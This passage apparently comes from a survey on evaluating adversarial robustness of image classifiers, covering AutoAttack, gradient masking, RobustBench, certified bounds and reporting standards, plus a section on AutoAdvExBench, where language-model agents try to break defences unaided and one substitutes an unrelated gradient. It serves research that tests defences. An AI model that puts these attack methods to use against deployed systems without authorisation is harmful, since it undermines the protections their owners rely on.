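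The test also gets harder with more inner points and easier with more planted edge points. For a defence by Mustafa and colleagues, the harder settings ranked three attacks correctly by strength. The original PGD attack had reduced robust accuracy to 32.32% and AutoPGD to 8.16%, and both found fewer planted examples as the test became harder. FAB, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation, had reduced robust accuracy to 0.71%, and it still found an error every time.

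A test can also be so hard that an attack fails it despite working well on the real defence. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time, then comparing the attack with random search. Being able to ease the test gives the evaluator a lot of freedom, since almost any attack will pass once the test is easy enough, so a published score is hard to interpret without the settings and the random-search result.

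### Two tests for detectors

If a defence rejects suspicious inputs, a successful attack has to change the label and avoid rejection. The regular test handles this by redrawing the planted point until the detector accepts it.

An attack that ignores the detector could still pass the test, because the detector was built for a different classification task and may reject few of the points that matter in the new one. The inverted test reverses the detector's decision and plants an example that the detector normally flags. The attack must then both change the label and trigger the detector, which it is unlikely to do reliably unless it takes the detector into account. Zimmermann and colleagues require a good attack to pass both versions of the test.

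### Eleven of thirteen evaluations fail

Zimmermann and colleagues ran the original evaluation code for 13 published defences on 512 CIFAR-10 images, with a passing score of 0.95. Eleven evaluations failed. Later attacks had already broken nine of those 11 defences, so they examined the other two more closely.

Sarkar and colleagues reported 60.15% robust accuracy for a defence based on a new training method. Their attack found a planted example on only 4% of images. The code had left batch normalisation in a mode that kept updating its statistics, so the model changed during the attack. Freezing the statistics and increasing the PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the rate of finding planted examples to 100%. The corrected attack lowered the defence's accuracy to 1% or less.

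Yang and colleagues had reported 99% for a detector. Their attack targeted only the classifier and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack, which fooled the classifier while imitating the internal features of a clean image, scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy to below 12%.

These two cases are the best evidence for the test, because a poor score led to the discovery of errors that nobody had reported. The overall result is harder to generalise because all 13 evaluations turned out to be flawed. The test caught 11 of them, which measures how often it catches a bad evaluation but not how often it rejects a good one.

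Nine of the 13 improved attacks passed the test, and four failed even though they had broken the defences they targeted. One of the four was an attack from AutoAttack's collection, used against the adversarial interpolation defence. Its poor score may mean that the defence's true robust accuracy is lower than AutoAttack measured, or that the planted examples were harder to find than the natural ones.

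### Why a weak attack can pass

Two flawed evaluations passed the test, including one of a defence by Sen and colleagues. Their attack tried to move each image away from the model's predicted label rather than from the true label, so it sometimes corrected a mistake the model had already made. The test can't detect this bug because its two-class model always labels the original image correctly.

The other was for feature scattering, the same defence that would pass at least two of the six indicators. Random search found an adversarial example for more than 75% of images, so the attack's good score was very little evidence that the attack was strong. Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't make the test hard enough even with 9,999 inner points.

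A planted example may also be easier to find than a natural one. The attack succeeds at any point across the readout's decision boundary, not only at the planted one, and the gradient may lead to many such points. Natural errors in a well-trained network could occupy much narrower regions.

Replacing the last layer can also remove the cause of the failure. With strong label smoothing, for example, cross-entropy PGD may miss an error because it pushes the input toward nine wrong classes at once. The test model has only one wrong class, so it doesn't have this problem. The DLR loss needs at least three classes, so an evaluator would have to change an attack that uses it before running the test.

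Zimmermann and colleagues therefore treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient. They also expect unusual defences to need their own versions of it. They adapted the test to an ensemble and to a classifier that compares features with class prototypes, but adapting it to a classifier that uses a generative model may not be possible.

### Later uses and simpler substitutes

Zhang and colleagues applied the binarization test to "Ensemble everything everywhere". The original evaluation code passed on only 60% of images, well below the 95% mark. This low pass rate fits the large drop in accuracy under Zhang and colleagues' stronger attack. With the test, an evaluator could have seen that the original attack was too weak before anyone designed a better one.

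Some papers use the indicators to check their own attacks. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) applied the software to PGD results on very large networks. *PASA* (2024), which proposes a detector, followed the advice on convergence by increasing PGD from 40 steps to 100, and found no significant loss of performance. This makes it less likely that the attack had stopped too early, but doesn't address the other five failures.

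Other recent work relies on checks of its own. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of small quantum machine-learning models, withholds a robustness claim if any of four conditions fails:

- PGD must succeed at a budget of 3, twenty times the largest budget in the study.
- SPSA must not reach a higher loss than PGD, apart from a tiny tolerance.
- The highest loss found must not fall as the budget grows.
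- PGD must reach a higher loss than a random perturbation.

All 50 sets of results passed. However, each check used a single example, and the condition on growing budgets can't fail because the evaluation carries every perturbation found at a smaller budget over to the larger ones. The separate PGD runs are more informative. Five of the 40 distinct sets broke the expected order, and publishing those runs was useful because the combined curve would have hidden this. Masking is a minor concern for the full model, whose accuracy fell from 72.5% to 6.5% at the largest ordinary budget.

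*Keep It Real* used a large-budget attack to compare defences that compress images. Every model except Hyperprior failed under 400 steps of PGD, and the paper reasonably attributes Hyperprior's apparent robustness to gradient masking. The paper also treats failure at a large budget as a sign that robustness at a small one is genuine, but the feature-scattering network shows that this inference is much weaker.

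*DRIFT* (2025) tests the gradient directly by measuring its length and comparing the slope it predicts in ten random directions with the slope measured by changing the image slightly in each direction. The median length was 1.67, and the two slopes differed by about 0.001 to 0.01. The paper takes these results as evidence that the defence doesn't mask its gradients.

That difference may be larger than it looks. A usual 224×224 ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so if the gradient has length 1.67, the slope in a random direction is typically only about $1.67/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.004$. If the reported difference is absolute, it is about as large as the slope, and a computed gradient of zero would have matched about as well. Even perfect agreement would only show that the gradient is correct, which doesn't rule out masking learned in training.

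Faulty attack software also remains a concern. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that many robustness tests still rely on unverified implementations and give different attacks unequal amounts of computation. Their benchmark, AttackBench, runs existing implementations under the same conditions and ranks them by how close to optimal their results are. This should help evaluators avoid code that finds adversarial examples but fails to return them. But a high rank on familiar models doesn't guarantee that an attack will work on a defence that disrupts the gradient in a new way.

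## Stronger attacks, gradient-free attacks and certified bounds

Even a well-tested attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Evaluators can lower that bound by improving the search and by running several attacks that fail for different reasons. A lower bound requires a proof, because an attack that finds no adversarial example does not show that none exists.

### How AutoPGD sets its step size

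PGD needs a step size, and the best one varies from network to network. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, so running the attack for longer adds little. Their AutoPGD needs only the number of iterations. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget, which can carry a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other, and halves the step size whenever progress is poor. Each iteration computes

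$$z^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha_t\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + 0.75\,(z^{t+1} - x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\big)$$

The first line is an ordinary PGD step with the current step size $\alpha_t$. The second takes three quarters of that step and adds a quarter of the previous move as momentum.

The attack reviews the step size at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 iterations, these come at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. AutoPGD halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

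- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since.

After halving the step size, AutoPGD returns to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there.

On the image used above to explain single-step training, whose margin at a share $t$ of the budget was $0.2 - 1.3t + 1.4t^2$, AutoPGD without momentum starts with steps of twice the budget. These steps jump between the two ends of the range, where the loss is lower than at the original image. Only about half of them raise the loss, so at iteration 22 AutoPGD halves the step size and returns to the original image. Steps of one full budget then alternate between $t = 1$ and $t = 0$, and the step size halves again at iteration 41. The next step reaches $t = 0.5$, where the margin is −0.1 and the model makes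 an error that PGD with a fixed step of one full budget would never have found.

AutoPGD is only slightly stronger than well-tuned PGD. Croce and Hein compared it with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks. With the cross-entropy loss, it beat the best of the six on 32 networks. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% under AutoPGD and 54.84% under the PGD version that most often did best. Switching that version to the margin loss lowered the average to 50.42%, so the choice of loss mattered more than AutoPGD's step-size rule. The rule's main advantage is that evaluators can't weaken the attack by choosing a bad step size.

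### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

1. AutoPGD with the cross-entropy loss, aimed at any wrong class.
2. AutoPGD with the targeted DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB, aimed at the same nine classes.
4. Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries.

FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It treats the boundary between the true class and the target class as flat, moves towards it and repeats. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every class's logit at each iteration, which takes too much computation and memory for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

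Square Attack makes random changes to square regions of the image and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error. It uses the model's scores but no gradient, so it can work where backpropagation gives a zero or misleading direction. For example, it was more effective than the gradient-based attacks FAB and AutoPGD on the k-winners-take-all network, whose output changes in jumps. The network's accuracy was 79.28% on clean images, and FAB did not lower it. AutoPGD lowered it to 39.99% with cross-entropy and 32.34% with targeted DLR, while Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%.

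Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks in the same evaluation. It is usually weaker on CIFAR-10, where the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 53.10% accuracy under Square Attack and 44.28% under AutoPGD with targeted DLR. Square Attack can also lose the score changes that guide it, for example if the model rounds its scores so coarsely that most small changes to the input don't affect them.

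AutoPGD with targeted DLR was the most reliable of the four attacks. It never left robust accuracy more than 12 points higher than the best single attack did. For the other three, the gap on the worst network was 89 points for AutoPGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB.

For randomised models, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each AutoPGD step and kept a Square Attack change only if it helped on average over 20 runs. They left out FAB because the images it produces lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can make the model classify them correctly again.

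### Counting survivors image by image

Suppose that, out of ten images, attack A breaks images 1 to 4 and attack B breaks images 3 to 7. Robust accuracy is 60% under A and 50% under B. Only images 8, 9 and 10 survive both attacks, so the combined figure is 30%. In general, for $n$ images and a set of attacks $\mathbb{A}$, the per-input worst case is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}}\ \mathbf{1}\big[\text{image } i \text{ survives attack } a\big]$$

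As with the ConjMask results, readers can't calculate the combined figure from the separate scores. If those scores are 60% and 50%, the combined figure could be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. On one network trained by bilateral adversarial training, accuracy was 29.73% under targeted DLR and 29.10% under FAB, but 26.93% under the four attacks combined.

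Each new attack tends to break fewer additional images. If attack C breaks images 2, 5 and 8, it lowers accuracy by 30 points alone, but by only 10 points after A and B, which already break two of those images. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, use this property to build a set of attacks automatically. Their method starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the attack and iteration count that break the most additional images per iteration. They prove that the resulting set achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same candidate attacks and total number of iterations.

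That guarantee covers only the network and images used to build the set. Liu and colleagues built one set for $\ell_\infty$ and one for $\ell_2$, each on a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, then ran both sets unchanged on 45 leading defences. They measured a lower robust accuracy than the best known figure for 29 of those defences.

### The 2020 evaluation

Croce and Hein first ran AutoAttack in 2020, on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For all but one of the 49 deterministic models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The accuracy was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight. For the one exception, the original evaluation had used PGD with 200 iterations and 180 restarts, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of its result. In seven of nine tests of randomised models, the accuracy was more than 10 points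 lower than reported.

The evaluation left out defences whose creators did not reply or could not supply a model or code, so these shares may not hold for all defences of that period. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

### RobustBench

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, made this test the basis of a public leaderboard. It ranks models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and lists both the AutoAttack figure and the lowest figure known from any attack. It excludes three kinds of model on which standard attacks often fail:

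- models whose gradient with respect to the image is generally zero;
- models with randomness at test time;
- models that run an optimisation loop on each input.

These rules exclude many obfuscated gradients, but not masking learned in training.

As of 2 April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. The model comes from a 2024 paper and was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. The network of Mądry and colleagues was still listed at 44.04%, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack in 2020. On CIFAR-100, the leading model had 42.66% robust accuracy.

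RobustBench also flags evaluations that may be unreliable. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the three gradient attacks. It is a warning sign for the same reason when black-box attacks beat white-box ones. The flag came from the k-winners-take-all network, whose accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when Square Attack was run with 30 restarts instead of one.

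As with that warning sign, the absence of a flag is only weak evidence. About a third of the CIFAR-10 entries also have no recorded result for this check.

### Additions that seemed to help

Some RobustBench entries add a component to an existing robust network, so readers can check whether the component helped. SODEF, which Lee and Kim also tested, adds a block that solves a differential equation. MeanSparse adds an operator that removes small variations in a network's features around their average. The table shows robust accuracy in percent, including the CIFAR-100 result, which comes from a second RobustBench page.

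| Addition | Dataset | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | CIFAR-10 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

Every addition seemed to improve the network's robustness by one to five points under AutoAttack, but every modified network had lower measured robustness than the original under a better attack. For MeanSparse, the better attack was AutoPGD with BPDA. For SODEF, it was AutoPGD computed on the original network and transferred to the modified one.

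The figures for the original networks are also upper bounds, so we can't conclude from them that the additions did harm, but the measured gains have disappeared. Under AutoAttack alone, a MeanSparse model would have led the CIFAR-10 ranking. The flag appears to mark the SODEF entry but none of the three MeanSparse entries, which makes MeanSparse a practical example of masking that Square Attack did not reveal.

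AutoAttack also overestimated the robustness of some models that RobustBench excludes, such as the diffusion purifiers and "Ensemble everything everywhere". Imbalanced gradients may be another weakness. Talluri reports that an attack Guo and colleagues designed for that problem beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

The leaderboard's "best known" column can also lag behind published research. Liu and colleagues reported improved figures for 29 leading defences in 2022, but the notes on the CIFAR-10 page credit none of its figures to their method.

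### Transfer attacks and guidance from a second network

The transfer attack on SODEF worked well because the attacker could use the network that SODEF was built on, and most of that network's weaknesses remained in SODEF. When the attacker uses an independently trained network instead, part of the perturbation exploits details of that network that SODEF does not share.

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, try to avoid this by using the other network only as a guide. At each step, their attack runs the current image through the defended network $f$ and a second network $h$ that has usable gradients. It then raises a loss with two parts:

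- The first part scales the logits of $f$ to unit length, multiplies them entry by entry by the logits of $h$, and computes the cross-entropy of the result.
- The second part rewards changes that make the logits of $f$ less like those for the clean image and more like the logits of $h$ for the attacked image.

The scaling keeps very large or small logits in $f$ from weakening the attack, and the second part gives the attack a direction when the gradient of $f$ alone doesn't provide a useful one.

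Naseer and colleagues tested the attack on a network with known masking, which they trained with single-step examples, large random starts and strong label smoothing. Increasing the smoothing raised the network's accuracy under PGD from 0% to about 75%. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent at 8/255, with 100 iterations for PGD and CW (PGD with the margin loss) and 50 for the guided attack.

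| Network | PGD | CW | Guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 46.8 | 45.8 | 44.7 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.1 | 52.0 | 51.9 |
| CIFAR-10, feature scattering | 68.6 | 60.6 | 40.9 |
| CIFAR-10, deliberately masked network | 72.9 | 64.6 | 29.7 |
| CIFAR-100, feature scattering | 42.0 | 24.6 | 1.1 |

The guided attack barely changes the figures for the first two networks but greatly lowers those for the last three, as expected if only those three mask their gradients.

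Some of this improvement may not have required the second network. On CIFAR-100, AutoPGD with the DLR loss had already lowered the feature-scattering network's accuracy to 3.0% without guidance. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack lowers the published feature-scattering network's accuracy to 36.64%, below the 40.9% that remains under the guided attack. The guided attack's clearest advantage is speed, since it took 87 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 683 for the full version of AutoAttack.

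Adding guided steps before Square Attack also lowered accuracy sharply, but Square Attack itself contributed little to the combined result. On the CIFAR-100 feature-scattering network, Square Attack alone left 24.7% accuracy, ten guided steps alone left 2.2%, and ten guided steps followed by 1,000 Square Attack queries left 1.0%.

### Adaptive attacks

AutoAttack uses the same procedure on every model, whereas an adaptive attacker first works out which part of a defence makes the search fail, then changes the attack to get around it. Croce and colleagues note that adaptive attacks are hard to standardise because the right change depends on the defence.

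*On Adaptive Attacks* re-evaluated 13 defences in 2020 and broke them all, although the original evaluations had often included adaptive attacks. An adaptive attack can therefore still be weak. The inventors of a defence may choose a poor substitute or overlook a component, and they have less reason than an outsider to keep trying after an attack fails. In 2025, researchers also used adaptive attacks to overcome 12 published defences for language models.

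### How well AI agents break defences

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do this work unaided. The agents are language models that can read files, run code and revise their attacks after seeing the results. Each agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget.

The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones written as exercises. To find the research code, Carlini and colleagues filtered more than 600,000 papers down to 211 suitable defences with public code. Most of the code still didn't run after a few hours of work, and they could reproduce only 46 papers.

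They count a defence as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. The agent with the best results on research code, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 research implementations and 13 of the 24 exercises. It worked through four stages, and the number of research implementations that passed each stage shows where it got stuck:

| Stage | Implementations |
|---|---|
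| Run the model correctly on an image | 31 |
| Make the model differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a successful FGSM attack | 13 |
| Carry out a successful PGD attack | 11 |

When an agent could run the model but not differentiate it, the cause was almost always a component with no usable derivative. In one case, an agent replaced the missing derivative with that of the sum of the pixel values, which gave a non-zero gradient unrelated to the model. When a gradient existed but following it didn't lead to errors, the agents never found a correct fix.

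The agents sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to masking. None of them broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because they kept calling functions that the version didn't have.

A later version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports higher attack success rates. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research implementations and 79% of the exercises, while several agents together broke 37% and 87%. These results come from 2025 models, so current agents may do considerably better.

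Even a perfect attacker might not reach 100% on this benchmark, because some defences are partly robust. For example, Mądry and colleagues' network keeps 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, just over half of its 87.14% on clean images, so AutoAttack would not have broken it by the benchmark's rule.

### What a certified bound adds

Proofs from a verifier bound true robust accuracy from below, while attacks bound it from above. For the same images,

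$$\text{certified} \le \text{true} \le \text{measured}$$

The gap between the outer figures has two parts:

$$\text{measured} - \text{certified} = \text{breakable images that the attacks missed} + \text{safe images without a proof}$$

A small gap means both the attack and the verifier did well. A large gap doesn't show which of them was weak, so the evaluator has to try a stronger attack, a stronger verifier or both.

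One simple way to certify an image is to track the lowest and highest value that each number inside the network can take. The earlier model, which rounds its input down to one decimal, has a margin of $r(x) - 0.45$. For an input of 0.52 and a budget of 0.02, $x$ lies between 0.50 and 0.54. Every value in that range rounds down to 0.5, so the margin is always 0.05 and the input is certified safe.

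With a budget of 0.05, $x$ can lie anywhere from 0.47 to 0.57. The rounded value is then 0.4 or 0.5, and the margin may be as low as −0.05. The method correctly does not certify the input, because 0.49 causes an error. PGD would fail at both budgets because the gradient is zero. The proof never uses the gradient, so the rounding cannot make it certify an unsafe input.

Tracking ranges can still fail to certify a safe input. Suppose one part of a network computes $x$, another computes $x - 0.1$, and the margin is the first minus the second, which is always 0.1. If $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the first part is at least 0.4 and the second is at most 0.5. The method subtracts these bounds and gets a lower bound of −0.1 on the margin, because it doesn't account for both parts depending on the same $x$.

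Training can make a network easier to verify. Croce and Hein report 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack for an MNIST network with a certified robust accuracy of 93.32%. If the proof is correct, no future attack at that budget can lower the measured accuracy by more than 0.64 points. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network with a smaller gap, 32.24% certified and 32.64% measured.

This greatly reduces the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean images, to 44.73%. The leading model on the leaderboard has a far higher measured robust accuracy but no listed lower bound. Croce and colleagues left certified figures out of their ranking because these figures often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for networks not trained for certification. Computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with one layer, so it's impractical for large models.

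A certificate can also be wrong if the software that produced it has bugs. Talluri cites SoundnessBench, a benchmark by He and colleagues that revealed bugs in three established verifiers. It therefore makes sense to attack certified images as well, because an adversarial example for one would prove that the proof or its implementation was wrong.

### Why CLEVER is not a certified bound

Some bounds do use gradients. If $m(x)$ is the margin and $K$ is at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere in the allowed region, then

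$$|m(x + \delta) - m(x)| \le K\,\|\delta\|$$

Therefore, no perturbation smaller than $m(x)/K$ within that region can change the label. For a margin of 0.3 and $K = 3$, the safe distance is 0.1. It is hard to find a $K$ that is large enough.

CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018, estimates $K$ by measuring the gradient at random points near the image and extrapolating to the largest value. If the steepest places cover only a tiny part of the region, the sample can miss them. In the example, an estimate of 0.5 instead of 3 would raise the supposed safe distance from 0.1 to 0.6.

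Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gives an extreme case. Take an ordinary, vulnerable network $g$ and pass each pixel value through a staircase before it reaches the network:

$$f(x) = g(h(x)), \qquad h(x) = \frac{\lceil 255x \rceil}{255}$$

The staircase has 255 steps between 0 and 1, so it hardly changes an image with the usual 8-bit pixel values. A perturbation of 8/255 still moves a pixel by eight steps, and the network remains vulnerable. But the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero at every sampled point and the estimate of $K$ is also zero. CLEVER's result therefore implies that no perturbation could change the network's output.

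One objection is that CLEVER is meant only for functions without jumps. Goodfellow answers this by replacing each jump with a very steep ramp. If the ramps cover a share $\rho$ of the range, the chance that $N$ random images with $d$ pixel values all miss them is $(1 - \rho)^{Nd}$. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and $\rho = 10^{-10}$, that chance is about 99.97%. The function now satisfies CLEVER's condition, but the estimate is still zero.

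The correct $K$ for this function is enormous, because the staircase makes the slope on a ramp $10^{10}$ times as steep. With that $K$, the formula would give a safe distance close to zero, which is a valid but useless bound. CLEVER instead overestimates the safe distance, and nothing in its output indicates the error.

Numerical rounding can have a similar effect, for example when a saturated unit returns a gradient of exactly zero. Goodfellow accepts that CLEVER may give reasonable estimates if its user knows about such problems and removes their cause. His example shows that a good score doesn't guarantee robustness, though it doesn't show that the score is badly wrong for ordinary networks.

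### What a report of attack results should state

Two robustness figures are comparable only if they describe the same task for the attacker. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, a short but usable statement would be that it labels 87.14% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and that 44.04% survive all four parts of AutoAttack at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. A full report should include:

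- The threat model, with the norm, the budget, the scale of the pixel values, and what the attacker knows. RobustBench marks models evaluated at 0.031 instead of 8/255, though the difference is only about 1%.
- Each attack's loss, number of iterations, step-size rule, restarts, target classes and queries. Attacks confined to part of an image also need the size and placement of the mask.
- The number of images and how the evaluator chose them. With 1,000 random images and a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points.
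- Clean accuracy, the result of each attack and the per-input worst case.
- For a randomised model, the number of draws per gradient and the rule for deciding when an image counts as broken.
- The adaptive attacks that the evaluator tried, including those that failed, and the results of any checks on them.
- A certified lower bound for the same images and budget, if there is one.

The separate results show which attack was more effective, but their average is misleading. In the ten-image example, the average of 60% and 50% is 55%, nearly twice the share of images that survived both attacks. Croce and colleagues report that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, drew criticism for averaging over attacks in this way.

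Other researchers also need the trained model, the attack code and the altered images. They can use the images to check that each perturbation stays within the budget and that the model misclassifies the altered image. Having the model also lets them run attacks developed after the report appeared. RobustBench asks for the model's weights for this reason. It temporarily accepts some results without weights, but marks those results as unverified and may remove them later.
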